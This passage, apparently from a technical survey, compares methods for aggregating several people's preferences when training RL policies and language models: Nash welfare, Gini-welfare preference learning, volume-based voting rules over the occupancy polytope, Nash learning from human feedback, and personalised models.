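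That ratio is hidden in the bound's constants. Zhong and colleagues keep it finite by adding a constant to every reward, which doesn't affect the comparisons. A large constant brings the ratio close to 1, but it also makes the geometric mean behave like the plain average, so Nash welfare gives much less priority to the worst-off. The amount of data needed can also differ through $C^*$, since each welfare function has its own best policy and the data may cover one better than another.

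In simulations with 24 parties in three clusters, joint learning came closer to the best Nash welfare than learning each reward separately. Both pooled methods stayed well below the best Nash welfare however much data they received, even when every party had equal total weight. The simulated rewards satisfied the shared-dimension assumption, so the result doesn't show whether the rewards of real groups satisfy it.

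### Comparisons that already judge fairness

Fairness-induced preference-based RL learns from comparisons made by a teacher who cares about several objectives. Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, assume the teacher scores a segment of behaviour by the generalised Gini welfare $W$ of its total rewards. If segments $x$ and $y$ have reward totals $R(x)$ and $R(y)$, with one entry per objective, the teacher prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(W(R(x))-W(R(y))\big)$. The learner fits one reward per objective to these comparisons, then trains a policy with PPO to maximise the Gini welfare of its expected returns.

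Keeping the rewards separate can lead to a better policy. In the experiments, the lowest total had a weight of 1 and the next lowest a weight of 0.5. A segment with totals (4, 4) then scores 6, while (10, 0) and (0, 10) score only 5 each. A learner with a single score per segment would always choose (4, 4), but with the separate rewards it can find that alternating between the other two averages (5, 5), which is better for both objectives.

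The 2023 experiments used the otter and abalone task, the resource-gathering grid, and a task controlling traffic lights at a four-sided intersection. The baselines were ordinary PPO and preference-based RL with a single reward. Charts without exact figures show that the new method had the highest Gini welfare and the least variation between objectives over 100 test runs per task. At the intersection, vehicles waited slightly longer in total, but waiting times were more equal across the four sides.

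The teachers were computer programs that applied the welfare function. In the journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026) made these programs short-sighted and error-prone, and report that the policies remained efficient and balanced. But simulated mistakes may not resemble human ones. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared simulated labels with crowd labels on three movement tasks, and found the simulated labels a good substitute only in some circumstances. Judgements of fairness seem harder to simulate than judgements of walking. The method also assumes that the teacher already weighs everyone's interests impartially, so it doesn't resolve disagreements between teachers.

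### Voting with the occupancy polytope

Voting rules use only rankings, so they avoid comparing people's reward scales. An MDP has infinitely many policies, so *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces a policy's rank with a volume. A policy's score for a person is the fraction of the occupancy polytope that the person likes no better than that policy. Multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the score unchanged.

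In the fork, the polytope is a line segment, so its volume is its length. The policy $p$ has a score of $p$ for group A, which benefits from time on the left, and $1-p$ for group B, which benefits from time on the right. B's score is the same whether B earns 4 per step or 1.

Four voting rules then work as follows:

- Quantile fairness maximises the lowest score, which gives $p=1/2$.
- Approval voting counts the people who place a policy in, say, their top 20%. No policy in the fork is in the top 20% for both groups, so the rule can only satisfy one of them.
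- Borda count maximises the sum of the scores. Here the sum is always 1, so every policy ties.
- The proportional veto core lets any share of the people block the same share of the policies. With two voters, A can rule out $p<1/2$ and B can rule out $p>1/2$, which leaves only the even split.

The rules differ more clearly if two people prefer the left and one prefers the right. Quantile fairness still gives $p=1/2$, because it does not depend on how many people prefer each side. Borda count maximises $2p+(1-p)$, so it always goes left. The veto core contains only $p=2/3$, because the two people who prefer the left can together veto any policy with $p<2/3$, and the third person can veto any with $p>2/3$.

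Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a score of at least $1/e\approx0.37$ for everyone, however many people there are. The polytope's centre of mass is such a policy, but an algorithm can often find a better one by searching for the highest score that one policy can give everyone. Given accurate volume estimates, this search takes polynomial time. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard if people approve only a small enough top fraction of policies, below one eighth. The complexity of Borda count is an open question.

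In the experiment, an inspector could visit one of five warehouses at a time. People disagreed about which warehouses mattered, and the scale of each person's penalties for incidents was random. With ten people, the Gini index of inequality was 0.06 for quantile fairness, 0.10 for Borda count, 0.20 for the utilitarian sum and 0.21 for max-min. The index was calculated from returns rescaled from 0 to 1 for each person, but the utilitarian and max-min rules optimised the raw returns. The comparison would be more informative if those rules also used rescaled returns.

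Using volumes avoids one arbitrary choice, but the compromise then depends on another, which is how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the fork has two identical roads to the left instead of one. Nobody's interests have changed, but policies that usually go left now make up more of the polytope, so quantile fairness moves from $p=0.5$ to about 0.71.

### Policies that no opponent beats

Nash learning from human feedback drops rewards altogether. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to Munos and others, who treat alignment as a game between two policies. A policy's score is its win rate against the opponent that does best against it:

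$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ \Pr(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $\Pr(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For a fixed opponent, the win rate is linear in $\pi$'s occupancy measure, so the minimum over opponents is concave. The recovered reward of an answer is its win rate against the current opponent, and ordinary RL can train on it.

This works even if the preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can represent these preferences, and a pooled Bradley-Terry model scores all three answers equally, so it doesn't favor any policy. The policy that gives each answer a third of the time is the only one that wins half its comparisons against every other policy.

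Zhong and colleagues extend the idea to fixed datasets by giving each party equal weight and lowering the win rates that the data support poorly. Their guarantee is loose. In the three-answer example, with one prompt and evenly spread comparisons, it requires about 3.4 million comparisons per party to ensure that no opponent's win probability exceeds the policy's by more than 0.1.

Win rates don't protect minorities. If 51% of people always prefer A and 49% always prefer B, the optimal policy always gives A. The approach avoids comparing the strength of people's preferences, but for the same reason it can't favour a minority with much more at stake.

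### Small groups, hidden groups and personal models

Max-min can give a single dissatisfied person as much influence as a million others. A pessimistic estimator makes this worse. Groups with little data have wide confidence sets and therefore low estimated returns, so the policy may favour them because they are poorly measured rather than badly off. Supporters of max-min can reply that a group's small size is a poor reason to neglect it, and that pooling errs in the opposite direction. Nash welfare, the veto core and a guaranteed minimum for each group are intermediate options. Collecting more comparisons from poorly measured groups addresses the measurement problem more directly.

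All methods that protect groups also depend on who defines the groups. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their equal weights as given, so splitting one party into two identical ones would double its influence on the average. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups, but someone must choose how many there are, and the method needs several comparisons from each rater. In their tests, the method assigned every simulated user to the correct group within four rounds, but real opinions may not fall into such distinct clusters.

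People can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the fork, if B's reports implied a benefit of 2 per step instead of 4, the max-min policy would move from $p=0.8$ to $p=0.67$, and B's true return would rise from 0.72 to 1.2. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kleine Buening and others that methods of this kind, including their own, are not strategy-proof, meaning that they allow such gains.

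A single policy may not have to compromise between users, because it can treat them differently. For example, a language model can give short answers to people who like them and long answers to everyone else. In an MDP, this means adding the user's identity to the state, so that each user has separate occupancies. Several methods can adapt to different preferences. MPO can mix its policies using weights that a user chooses, and *Preference-based Multi-Objective* (2025) trains one policy that takes the weights as an input. Siddique and colleagues' inference-time method steers a trained policy towards a new welfare goal without retraining it.

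Giving each user a personal model resolves disagreements about style more easily than disagreements about shared consequences. A traffic light can't be green for every road, and an inspector can't visit every warehouse at once. Even a private answer can affect other people, for example if it explains how to make a weapon. A developer can personalise the choices that affect only the user, but still needs a common rule for the rest.
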